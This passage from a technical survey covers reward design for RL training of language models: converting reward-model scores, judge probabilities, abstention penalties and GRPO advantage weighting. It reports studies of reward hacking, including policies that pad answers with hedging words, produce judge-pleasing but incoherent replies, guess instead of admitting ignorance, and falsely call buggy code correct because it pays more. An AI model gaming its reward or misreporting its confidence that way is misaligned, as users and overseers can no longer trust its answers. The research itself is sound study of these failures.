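| Skywork V1 | 99% / 42% | 68% / 60% | 97% / 53% |
| Skywork V2 | 98% / 45% | 67% / 60% | 96% / 50% |
| GRM | 97% / 41% | 67% / 59% | 83% / 79% |
| ArmoRM | 93% / 35% | 66% / 59% | 85% / 56% |

The median cut lowered discriminative ability from between 93% and 99% to about 67%, and for every model it had a worse average of the two measures than the raw score. Discriminative ability would fall even if the scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. If a quarter of the answers are correct, a median cut passes all of them and a third of the wrong ones, so only two thirds of the correct–wrong pairs get different verdicts. The benefit therefore comes from where the cuts fall, not from having fewer reward values.

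Clustering did better, but it made some correct and wrong answers tie. As a result, GRM's clustered scores put every correct answer above every wrong one on only 35% of prompts, compared with 83% for its raw scores. The gain for Skywork V1 is uncertain. In the test of different numbers of passes, its specificity with the default four was only 44%, barely above the raw score's 42%.

### What happened in training

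To see whether clustering reduces reward hacking, Viswanathan and colleagues built two reward models with a known flaw. Most of the training comparisons favored responses that followed the instructions over ones that didn't. The rest paired two equally correct (or equally wrong) responses and favored the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". These spurious preferences made up 10% of the data for one reward model and 20% for the other.

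With 20% spurious preferences, policies trained on the raw score first got better at following instructions, then got worse as they hedged more. One policy answered a riddle with "Casino" early on, but by step 112 it was adding "possibly" to nearly every clause. With 10%, the policy still got worse at following instructions, though without such obvious hedging. With clustering, the policies hedged a little in both cases but maintained their performance on the main task.

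They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the four ordinary reward models at two strengths of KL penalty, with three runs each. They tested the results on instruction following and two sets of mathematics problems, which gave 24 comparisons. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10, and the other 14 showed no significant difference.

The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, show what these counts can hide. The model scored 47.2% before training.

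| Reward model | Raw, weak KL penalty | Clustered, weak KL penalty | Raw, strong KL penalty | Clustered, strong KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

The largest gains came from limiting damage. With ArmoRM, training on the raw score ruined the model's mathematics, and clustering prevented most of the loss but still left the model below its starting point. The most worrying result is the 33.4% with Skywork V2, which is 18 points below the raw score's result. It counts as "no significant difference" because one of the three runs collapsed, which made the standard deviation 28 points. (The model in that run answered the examples in its prompt instead of the question, a failure that also occurred with raw scores.)

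The 24 comparisons also come from only eight pairs of training setups, each tested three times, so they aren't independent. Ten clear wins and no clear losses are still good evidence that clustering is worth trying with a reward model of doubtful quality. Viswanathan and colleagues tried only one base model and GRPO, so we don't know whether clustering works with other models or training algorithms.

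### Clipping and squashing

Two transforms lie between the raw score and a cut. *Clipping* sets every score beyond a limit equal to the limit. *Squashing* passes the score r through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at both ends:

squashed score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − c)/T))

The center c acts as the threshold, and T controls the steepness. The curve approaches a pass/fail cut at c as T shrinks. With a large T, it is nearly a straight line over the range of the scores, so GRPO's advantages approach those of the raw score.

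Suppose a group contains seven of the Wimbledon answers. The table compares their advantages when computed from raw scores, scores clipped to the range −20 to −5, a sigmoid with c = −17 and T = 1, and a pass/fail threshold of −17.

| Answer | Score | Raw | Clipped | Sigmoid | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djokovic (correct) | −1.3 | +1.39 | +1.28 | +0.95 | +0.87 |
| Strýcová (correct) | −1.7 | +1.34 | +1.28 | +0.95 | +0.87 |
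| Hsieh (correct) | −8.2 | +0.52 | +0.78 | +0.95 | +0.87 |
| Cabal (correct) | −15.4 | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.57 | +0.87 |
| Sock (wrong) | −18.8 | −0.81 | −0.90 | −1.00 | −1.15 |
| Farah (correct) | −19.3 | −0.87 | −0.98 | −1.12 | −1.15 |
| Hingis (wrong) | −21.9 | −1.20 | −1.09 | −1.31 | −1.15 |

Clipping barely changes the advantages, and Juan Sebastián Cabal's correct answer still counts as below average. The sigmoid corrects this. Its output also changes gradually near −17, where the cut jumps from fail to pass, which helps when the designer isn't sure where the threshold belongs.

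But GRPO can undo the squashing. If the group contains only Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh, their squashed scores are all above 0.999. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its tiny standard deviation turns these into advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, almost the same as with the raw scores. Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator, but this dampens only the tiniest differences. A designer can avoid the problem by rounding the squashed scores or by using an algorithm that doesn't divide by the spread within each group.

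Viswanathan and colleagues clipped the most extreme 20% of scores but did not test squashing. Clipping raised specificity by 2 points for Skywork V1 and lowered it for the other three reward models. In the hedging experiment, clipping worked well with 10% spurious preferences but failed badly with 20%. Clipping limits how much a response can gain from an extreme score, but it preserves the differences between middle scores, where hedging can still earn a higher reward.

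Oversensitivity may also explain why the *Tulu 3* team got worse results in 2024 when it added a reward model's scores to its pass/fail rewards. When every response in a batch is correct, the verifier's rewards are all equal, so only the reward model's scores distinguish the responses. If those scores vary as widely as Skywork V1's did on the Wimbledon prompt, a wrong answer could score higher than a correct one, despite the correct one's 10-point bonus. HERO, a 2025 method, limits this by keeping the reward model's scores within separate ranges for responses that pass and fail the verifier.

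### A judge's verdict or its probability

Su and colleagues compared two kinds of reward on college-level exam questions in dozens of subjects: a judge's sampled verdicts and the probabilities the judge assigned to those verdicts. They used two judges, which checked each response against a reference answer. One had 72 billion parameters, and the other had 7 billion and was trained on the larger one's verdicts. The table gives accuracy on 6,000 test questions for three training algorithms.

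| Algorithm | 7B judge, verdict | 7B judge, probability | 72B judge, verdict | 72B judge, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 27.3% | 31.2% | 26.6% | 30.3% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 30.0% | 28.4% | 30.6% |
| REINFORCE++ | 29.1% | 29.0% | 30.3% | 28.8% |

The probability did better than the pass/fail reward with two algorithms and no better with the third. On school mathematics, the two rewards were within a point of each other in all six comparisons.

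Su and colleagues suggest that the judges were almost always confident about mathematics, while the other subjects had more ambiguous cases, where a probability is a more cautious reward than a pass/fail verdict. Sampling the verdicts also added noise. A verdict that passes with probability p gives the same average reward as using p directly, but it has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at a probability of 0.6 and only 0.01 at 0.99. So using the probability should help mainly when the judge is unsure, which fits the difference between mathematics and the other subjects.

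The experiment sampled pass or fail from the score, so it didn't test a fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would always pass a response scored 0.6, which would remove the randomness but also hide the judge's uncertainty.

The results may not carry over to GRPO either. Su and colleagues standardized rewards over a whole batch, so a gap between 0.97 and 0.99 stays small. In a GRPO group with four responses at 0.97 and four at 0.99, the advantages are −1 and +1, even if all eight are correct. The gap may reflect only wording, which training would then reinforce. Marking all eight as passes would give each an advantage of zero.

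### Several small verdicts

Another way to get a graded reward is to ask the judge several yes-or-no questions and average the answers. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, a judge checked each item separately, and the reward was the share of items the response passed. The researchers compared this checklist reward with one verdict on the whole response, using two judges of different sizes.

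| Judge | One overall verdict | Share of checklist items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.8% | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.6% | 85.0% |

These scores are from IFEval, a test of instruction following that a program can grade. The model started at 73.9%. The checklist helped with the weaker judge but not with the stronger one.

The judges' error rates may explain this. When GPT-OSS-20B gave an overall verdict, it passed 48% of the responses that were correct under IFEval's rules and 34% of those that were incorrect. When it judged single items, it marked as satisfied 87% of the items that a response met and 28% of those it didn't.

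Suppose a checklist has six items and a response misses one. The overall verdict gives a fully correct response an average reward 0.14 higher than this near miss, and the checklist a reward only 0.10 higher. But the overall verdict's noise has a standard deviation of about 0.49, against 0.14 for the checklist, because errors on separate items partly cancel out. The difference is therefore about 0.3 standard deviations with the overall verdict and 0.7 with the checklist. With GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation gives 0.55 and 0.65, so there is much less to gain. (It assumes that errors on different items are independent, which makes the checklist look somewhat better than it is.)

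The quality of the checklist had a larger effect than the choice between the two rewards. In shorter runs with the smaller judge, the trained model scored 75.1% with checklists it had written before training, 82.4% with checklists written by DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with the true list of constraints.

*OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a bigger advantage for graded rewards in training image generators. The graded judge splits a prompt into questions about objects, colors and positions, and scores the image by the share it satisfies. The binary judge gives only a pass or fail for whether the image matches the prompt. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt asked for, one generator's score rose from 0.66 to 0.68 with the binary judge or 0.77 with the graded one. A second generator's score rose from 0.68 to 0.70 with the binary judge or 0.79 with the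 graded one.

Unlike the binary judge, the graded judge split up the prompt and gave finer scores. UnifiedReward, an existing reward model with continuous scores, raised the generators to 0.73 and 0.74. This suggests that finer scores account for part of the gain, though UnifiedReward also differs from the binary judge in other ways.

Liu and colleagues also prove that a graded reward ranks images at least as well as a binary one. If 10% of images satisfy all four questions in a list, and 30%, 30%, 20% and 10% satisfy three, two, one and none, a binary reward correctly orders only 24% of the pairs that differ in quality, while the graded reward orders all of them. The proof assumes that the judge answers every question correctly. Viswanathan and colleagues worry that many differences in score don't reflect quality. An image prompt that asks for three red cups on a table suits the proof's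 assumption well, because each part is easy to check and a near miss is better than a complete failure. A reward model's overall score for a chat response isn't divided into parts that can be checked this way.

### Letting a comparison set the bar

A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so a score of −10 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. One solution is to compare each response with a reference response to the same prompt. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses, and the standard formula gives the probability that a response beats the reference as a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. A response passes if this probability is above one half, so the threshold for each prompt is the score of its reference response.

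In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used this idea to train a companion chatbot. A response earned 1 for empathy if a trained judge rated it above a medium-quality reference answer, and 0 otherwise. They removed prompts on which the policy already beat the reference reliably, because the policy learns nothing from a prompt when every response earns 1.

Their second reward was 1 if a judge decided that a response sounded human. One version of this judge saw only the response and was right 91% of the time on test data, but the policy trained on it learned to write natural-sounding replies that ignored the logic of the conversation. A judge that also saw the earlier messages worked better in training, although its test accuracy was slightly lower. The first judge was consistently wrong about incoherent replies, and no pass/fail threshold could have fixed this because the judge didn't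 see the earlier messages.

A pass/fail threshold can also separate the quality the designer wants to reward from other influences on the score. *R3S* rewards a translation of a mathematics problem if the model can solve the translated version in at least one of several attempts. Much of the variation in the natural graded alternative, the share of successful attempts, is luck. If the model has a one-in-three chance of solving a faithful translation on each attempt, it will succeed at least once in eight attempts 96% of the time. The share of successes would average 33% with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so it would rank equally good translations almost at random. With easy enough problems, the pass/fail reward failed only 5% of correct translations and passed 2% of incorrect ones.

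### When to ask for a verdict and when for a probability

A pass/fail verdict works well for questions the judge can settle, such as whether a short answer matches a reference. It is also safer with GRPO, which magnifies small differences in the judge's confidence. Applying a fixed threshold to the judge's probability is better than sampling the verdict, because sampling adds noise for no benefit.

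Using the judge's probability as the reward is better than converting it to pass or fail when many cases are ambiguous and the judge's confidence is accurate. To check the judge's confidence, people can grade a sample of the responses it rated between 0.6 and 0.8. If its confidence is accurate, about 70% of them should be correct. If the judge is overconfident about long or polished answers, using its probability rewards length and polish. When the judge gives no probability, averaging several sampled verdicts can replace it but takes more compute.

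Pass/fail and graded rewards can also be combined by rounding probabilities above 0.9 to 1 and those below 0.1 to 0, and leaving the rest unchanged. Correct responses at 0.97 and 0.99 then both receive 1, while a doubtful response at 0.6 keeps its intermediate reward. None of these experiments tested this combination, so it needs a trial run against plain pass/fail verdicts.

To compare ways of converting a reward model's score, the designer can write a dozen or more prompts, each with several equally good answers and several wrong ones, and compute discriminative ability and specificity for each conversion. A conversion isn't worth using if it makes good answers tie with wrong ones as well as with one another, as the median cut often did. If the raw scores put many wrong answers above correct ones, the designer needs a better reward model, because every conversion in this section starts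 from the same ranking.

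## Scoring an answer of "I don't know"

A pass/fail reward gives 0 to a wrong answer and normally gives 0 to "I don't know" as well, so a policy trained on it never scores lower by guessing. Adding a third reward value can make "I don't know" score higher than a wrong answer. The size of that value determines how confident the policy must be for answering to have the higher expected reward.

### Why guessing pays

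Suppose a policy has probability p of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, then answering earns p on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore earns more on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, guessing a stranger's birthday earns about 1/365 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

GRPO also gives wrong answers and abstentions the same negative advantage when their group contains a right answer, so training discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer.

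In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic to explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods. They trace some of these errors to pretraining, where a model can't work out facts that follow no pattern and that it has rarely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use binary grading with no credit for abstaining. On those benchmarks, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. The paper concludes that more hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

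This argument is about incentives and doesn't show how far training follows them. Later papers accept that the incentive exists and add to the argument. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates it and extends it to reward models that favor long, confident text. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out that penalizing mistakes doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its own chance of being right. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, note that the confidence such scoring rules refer to can't be observed, and instead use success rates that a checker can measure.

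### Choosing the penalty

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose keeps 1 for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, but gives a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), where t is a chosen confidence threshold. The average reward for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Reward for a wrong answer | Average at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
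|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | −3 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

Other three-valued rewards work the same way. If a correct answer earns c, an abstention a and a wrong answer w, answering pays when

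p > (a − w)/(c − w)

| Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

Half a point for abstaining therefore has the same effect on the decision as a one-point deduction for a mistake.

The designer has to choose the threshold, since the formula doesn't set it. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm depends on the user and the application. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the prompt, as some exams do when they deduct points for wrong answers. A single model can then do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence exceeds the stated one.

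The penalty also makes the checker's mistakes more expensive. If the checker fails a share f of correct answers, a policy with confidence p passes only p(1 − f) of the time, so answering pays only when p exceeds t/(1 − f). With t = 0.9 and f = 10%, that means never. This is a real concern for exact matching. Terven and colleagues had 150 responses reviewed by a person with AI help, and 40 of the 62 that exact matching had marked wrong turned out to be correct. (They chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so this isn't an estimate of the overall error rate.)

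### How exact-match training removes abstention

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured how much training reduced abstention in search agents. They took questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and removed the passages containing those answers, so the right response was to abstain. A 7-billion-parameter model abstained on 47% of these questions before training. They then trained it on answerable questions with an exact-match reward, using a prompt that allowed abstention. Within 100 steps, abstention fell to between 3% and 14% across three runs.

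The models' original abstentions, though, depended little on whether a question could be answered. Every model that Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was removed, so many of the abstentions that training eliminated were on answerable questions. On seven ordinary question sets, training raised the share of all questions answered correctly from 28.8% to 36.5% but lowered the share of given answers that were correct from 41.1% to 37.2%.

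Those figures imply that the original model answered about 70% of the questions and the trained model about 98%, and that roughly 27% of the extra answers were right. The trained model is therefore better only for users who would rather get an answer with a roughly 27% chance of being right than "I don't know".

The published Search-R1 agent, which also learned from an exact-match reward, abstained on 0.2% of the deleted-evidence questions under its usual prompt. When Yang and colleagues gave it a prompt that permits abstention, it abstained on 36.6% of them, and on 30.2% of the same questions with the evidence intact. A plausible explanation is that training can only discourage responses that the policy samples. If the training prompt never offers abstention, the policy rarely tries it, so training does little to discourage it and a later prompt can still elicit it.

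Yang and colleagues' own reward gives 1 for abstaining when the evidence is missing, 0 for abstaining when it is available and −0.1 for a wrong answer. The trained agent abstained on 37.6% of deleted-evidence questions and 27.8% of intact ones, so its abstentions were still not well targeted. In one run without the penalty for wrong answers, the agent abstained on 20.6% of deleted-evidence questions, compared with 39.6% in a matching run with it. The share of given answers that were correct on the ordinary question sets also fell, from 48.4% to 42.3%. In a separate set of runs, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.2 increased abstention from 31.3% to 44.9% but lowered accuracy on intact questions from 24.7% to 20.9%.

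### How GRPO moves the threshold

A designer who sets a penalty of 0.1 for wrong answers intends the policy to answer whenever it is more than 9% confident, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can override that threshold.

When a group contains only two reward values, the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the advantages, as with pass/fail rewards. If four responses in a group of eight are wrong and four abstain, the abstentions get an advantage of +1 and the wrong answers −1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 or 9. Yang and colleagues prove that the size of the penalty has no effect on the advantages in any group that has both wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers.

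If seven responses abstain and one answers, the answer's advantage is +2.65 when it is right and −2.65 when it is wrong. Training therefore reinforces answering on average only when the answer is more likely right than wrong, whatever penalty the designer chose. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this result, finding that the effective penalty is 1 and the threshold moves to one half when few rollouts answer. The policy abstains far too often if the intended threshold is 9% and answers too often if it is 90%.

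Yang and colleagues saw the first of these errors. With a penalty of 0.1 and the usual division, their policy was abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps.

Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its spread keeps the intended threshold. In the group with one answer, the advantage is then 0.875 for a right answer and −0.875 times the penalty for a wrong one. These average to zero when p, the chance of a right answer, equals t. But large penalties now produce large updates. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) warns that if prompts carry different thresholds, those with high thresholds can dominate training. It multiplies all three rewards by 1 − t, so that a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. The average reward for answering becomes p − t, which still changes sign at p = t but never exceeds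 1 in size.

### When a policy stops answering altogether

Even with the threshold intact, a policy may not apply it to each question separately. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the division on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. At that accuracy, answering every problem breaks even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. They trained for 100 steps with penalties above and below this value.

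| Penalty | Intended threshold | "I don't know" on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.87 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

The model abstained on 2% of problems before training. At penalties below 2.34, it kept answering most problems on which its success rate was below the threshold. At the highest penalty, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. If it had followed the thresholds, it would have learned to abstain on the hard problems and answer the easy ones. Whether it abstained seems to have depended more on its average accuracy over all problems than on its chances on any one problem, presumably because "I don't know" is the same response to every question, so reinforcing it on one makes it more likely on the rest.

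A policy that always abstains is unlikely to recover. Every response earns 0, so every advantage is 0, and the reward stops changing the policy. The KL penalty may not prevent a collapse into always abstaining. *Abstention as an Action* shows that in its model a true KL penalty allows this collapse more readily than the simpler distance penalty that theorists often use instead.

The run with a penalty of 2.93 kept answering for a different reason. At first, answering earned less reward on average than saying "I don't know", but the model's accuracy on the problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, and from then on answering earned more. Bottman and Oblomkov describe such cases as a race between two effects: the policy moves toward the safe option while its attempts at the harder one get better.

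They studied the race mostly in tasks where the safe option is dishonest. For example, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. Answering "correct" earns a reward of b without any check, while answering "buggy" earns r only if the model supplies an input on which the function fails. If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, the honest answer to a buggy function earns pr on average, so falsely answering "correct" earns more whenever pr/b is below 1.

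The clearest results come from a logic task with the same structure. At a starting ratio of 0.95, four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48% honest answers, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as their proofs improved. In four control runs, the honest answer was rewarded at random with the same starting average, so better proofs did not raise the reward, and all four runs ended at 1% or less. At a ratio of 0.80, honest answers nearly disappeared in every run, even with the checker. Answering honestly would have become the better choice once the proofs were good enough, but by then the policy rarely did it.

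This suggests starting with generous terms and tightening them later. On a harder version of the logic task, three runs that started at a ratio of 0.92 fell to between 4% and 15% honest. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained the same starting model with a reward for valid proofs only, then switched to the same payoffs. It stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. For abstention, the equivalent would be a mild penalty that rises once the policy's accuracy on the questions it answers passes the next threshold. They didn't test this on "I don't know", and the policy could stop abstaining while the penalty is still mild.

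### Asking for a particular confidence

Terven and colleagues tested whether a policy can learn to follow a threshold stated in the prompt. They trained Qwen3-14B on short trivia questions with thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. They used the rescaled reward and did not divide by the spread. The twelve runs covered four setups with three random seeds each. In one setup, the fixed-cost control, the thresholds in the prompts varied, but the reward always used 0.75.

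The score in this table is the rescaled reward averaged over all questions, so always abstaining would score 0.

| Method | Score | Questions answered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold in the prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Trained, reward follows the requested threshold | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Trained, fixed-cost control | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% |

Training made the model much more cautious. When the reward followed the requested threshold, wrong answers fell from 34 to 6 per 100 questions, but right answers also fell, from 45 to 22. The resulting score is barely better than that of a model that never answers.

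The model had also learned very little about the thresholds. Raising the requested threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of questions answered by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points in the fixed-penalty control. The wording of the prompt alone produced as large a drop, so the drop can't be credited to the reward. The reward that followed the threshold scored higher than the control with two seeds and lower with the third, and the 99% interval for the difference runs from −0.022 to +0.084.

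One likely obstacle is that the threshold often cancels out. If all eight responses in a group are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes that change. The threshold therefore affects training only in groups that mix answers and abstentions. The runs were also short, with 504 questions and 252 updates each, so a longer run might do better.

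An earlier comparison by the same researchers leaves little doubt that some penalty is better than none when mistakes matter. They trained the same model once with the binary reward and once with a threshold-based penalty, then scored both versions at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8. On TriviaQA, the model scored −0.133 with the binary reward and +0.034 with the penalty. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, it scored −0.347 and −0.037, so even the version trained with the penalty would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time.

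### Rewarding an accurate confidence

Another approach is to have the model always answer and state how confident it is. Users can then apply whatever threshold suits them. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a reward for this, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

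The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is. A correct answer with q = 1 scores 1, a wrong answer with q = 1 scores −1, and a wrong answer with q = 0 scores 0.

To see why the formula rewards truthful confidence, average it over the two outcomes. If the answer is right with probability p,

E[R] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so the average reward is highest when the policy's stated confidence q matches p, its true chance of being right. With p = 0.8, the average reward is 0.64 for q = 0.8, 0.60 for q = 1 and 0.55 for q = 0.5. The first term grows with p, so a policy that reports its confidence accurately still gets more reward by being right more often.

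The logarithmic score lacks the second property, although it too is best on average when q equals p. Combined with the reward for correctness, it then averages p − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy measured with natural logarithms. This is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65, so a policy with a 40% chance of being right would get a higher average reward by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) traces the problem to the logarithmic penalty being unbounded, whereas the Brier penalty can't exceed 1.

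*Beyond Binary Rewards* confirmed the prediction on a toy task in which the model must predict an uncertain outcome.

| Confidence term | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 34.4% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Logarithmic | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence on nearly every task, which made it perfectly calibrated but useless. The model trained with the Brier score had a calibration error of about 2 percentage points and still made real predictions. Designers who train for calibration should therefore always track other measures as well.

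RLCR doesn't require choosing a penalty in advance, but it leaves whoever reads the answer to decide whether to rely on it. A guess with an honest confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, more than the 0 for a wrong answer with no confidence. The policy will therefore keep guessing, and the approach helps only if users or a later program act on the stated confidence.

### Leaving the decision to a second model

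Terven and colleagues got their best results without training the answering model. They sampled four answers to each of 2,000 training questions and trained a copy of the model to predict which ones were correct. They then used separate questions to adjust the predicted probabilities to match actual success rates. At test time, this selector released an answer only if the estimated probability that it was correct exceeded the requested threshold.

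On TriviaQA, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions with an error rate of 14.5%, and scored +0.042. A simpler filter, based on the original model's estimate of whether its answer was true, released 20.2% with an error rate of 23.0% and scored +0.024. Unlike the trained policies, the selector followed the requested threshold closely, releasing about 41% of answers at 0.65 and 21% at 0.85. Each selector took about 40 minutes to train, compared with two hours for each reinforcement learning run. However, the selector adds a scoring step to every answer.

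Using a selector separates two jobs that a three-valued reward combines. The policy learns to find the best answer, a task well suited to a pass/fail reward, and the selector determines whether that answer is good enough to show. Changing the threshold then requires no retraining. Terven and colleagues didn't combine the selector with a policy trained on pass/fail rewards, whose answers might be harder to assess.

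The selector didn't transfer well to other questions. On NQ-Open it released 9.5% of answers, 43% of them wrong by exact match, and scored −0.012. Terven and colleagues had calibrated its probabilities on TriviaQA and left them unchanged. A designer using a selector on a new kind of question should therefore first recalibrate it on a few hundred graded answers of that kind.

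## Turning passes and failures into training updates

Two training runs with the same policy, prompts and checker can optimize for different goals if their algorithms weight the checker's verdicts differently. The weighting determines how much an improvement on a hard prompt counts compared with an equal improvement on an easy one.

### Three objectives from the same verdicts

Let p be the probability that the policy passes a given prompt, and π(y) the probability it assigns to a response y. Let s(y) be the gradient of log π(y), the change in the parameters that makes y more likely. The average of s over the policy's own responses is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. If the reward r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average of r × s is ∇p, the direction that raises the pass probability fastest.

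Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, used these facts to show that several popular algorithms each maximize h(p), averaged over prompts, for some increasing function h. The average update for a prompt is ∇p times a weight equal to the slope of h at p, so integrating the weight gives h.

Plain policy gradient multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability, s, by the response's reward. The average update is ∇p, the gradient of the pass probability, so the weight on ∇p is 1 and the objective is p.

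Idealized rejection sampling keeps drawing responses until it has a fixed number of passes, then averages s over those. Passes make up a fraction p of all responses, so the average is ∇p/p. The weight on ∇p is 1/p, which integrates to log p.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For pass/fail rewards and a large group, the mean is p, the probability of passing, and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting the mean doesn't change the average update, because s, the gradient of the log-probability, averages to zero. The average update is therefore ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p).

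| Algorithm | Objective | Weight | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Idealized rejection sampling | log p | 1/p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| GRPO | 2·arcsin(√p) | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |

The weights determine how much a gain on one prompt counts relative to a gain on another. Suppose an update could raise one prompt's pass rate from 5% to 10%, another's from 50% to 55%, or a third's from 90% to 95%. Plain policy gradient counts all three gains equally. Under log p, they count as 0.69, 0.10 and 0.05. Under GRPO's objective, they count as 0.19, 0.10 and 0.19, which favors both hard and nearly solved prompts.

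The update also depends on ∇p, which varies with p, so a large weight can still produce a small update. In the simplest case, where one parameter controls the log-odds of passing, ∇p is p(1 − p). GRPO's average update is then √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.22 when p is 5% or 95%. The update is still largest for prompts the model passes half the time, though GRPO favors these prompts less strongly than plain policy gradient does.

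The choice of h wouldn't matter if there were only one prompt, since raising p raises every h(p), or if the policy were flexible enough to reach a pass rate of 1 on every prompt. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h over plain p, and compare the question to the old debate over which loss function is best for classification. But real policies have limited capacity and training time, so the weights still affect which prompts improve first.

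### What a finite group changes

These weights assume unlimited sampling. With a group of N responses, a rejection sampler that averages over whatever passes it finds, and skips the prompt if there are none, has the weight

(1 − (1 − p)^N)/p

With N = 1 this weight is 1, the same as plain policy gradient, and it approaches 1/p only as N grows. GRPO's weight also shrinks when groups are small. Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that at a 5% pass rate, a group of eight produces on average only 54% of the update that an unlimited group would.

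| Weight with a group of 8 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 6.7 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| GRPO | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The extra emphasis on hard prompts is much weaker in practice than in the first table. When p is 5%, two thirds of groups of eight contain no pass and contribute nothing to the update. A group that does contain a pass has an observed pass rate of at least 12.5%, so the prompt looks easier than it is. With one pass in eight, GRPO gives that pass an advantage of 2.65, whereas the true pass rate would give 4.36. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that groups with both passes and failures underestimate the advantage of correct responses to hard prompts, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias.

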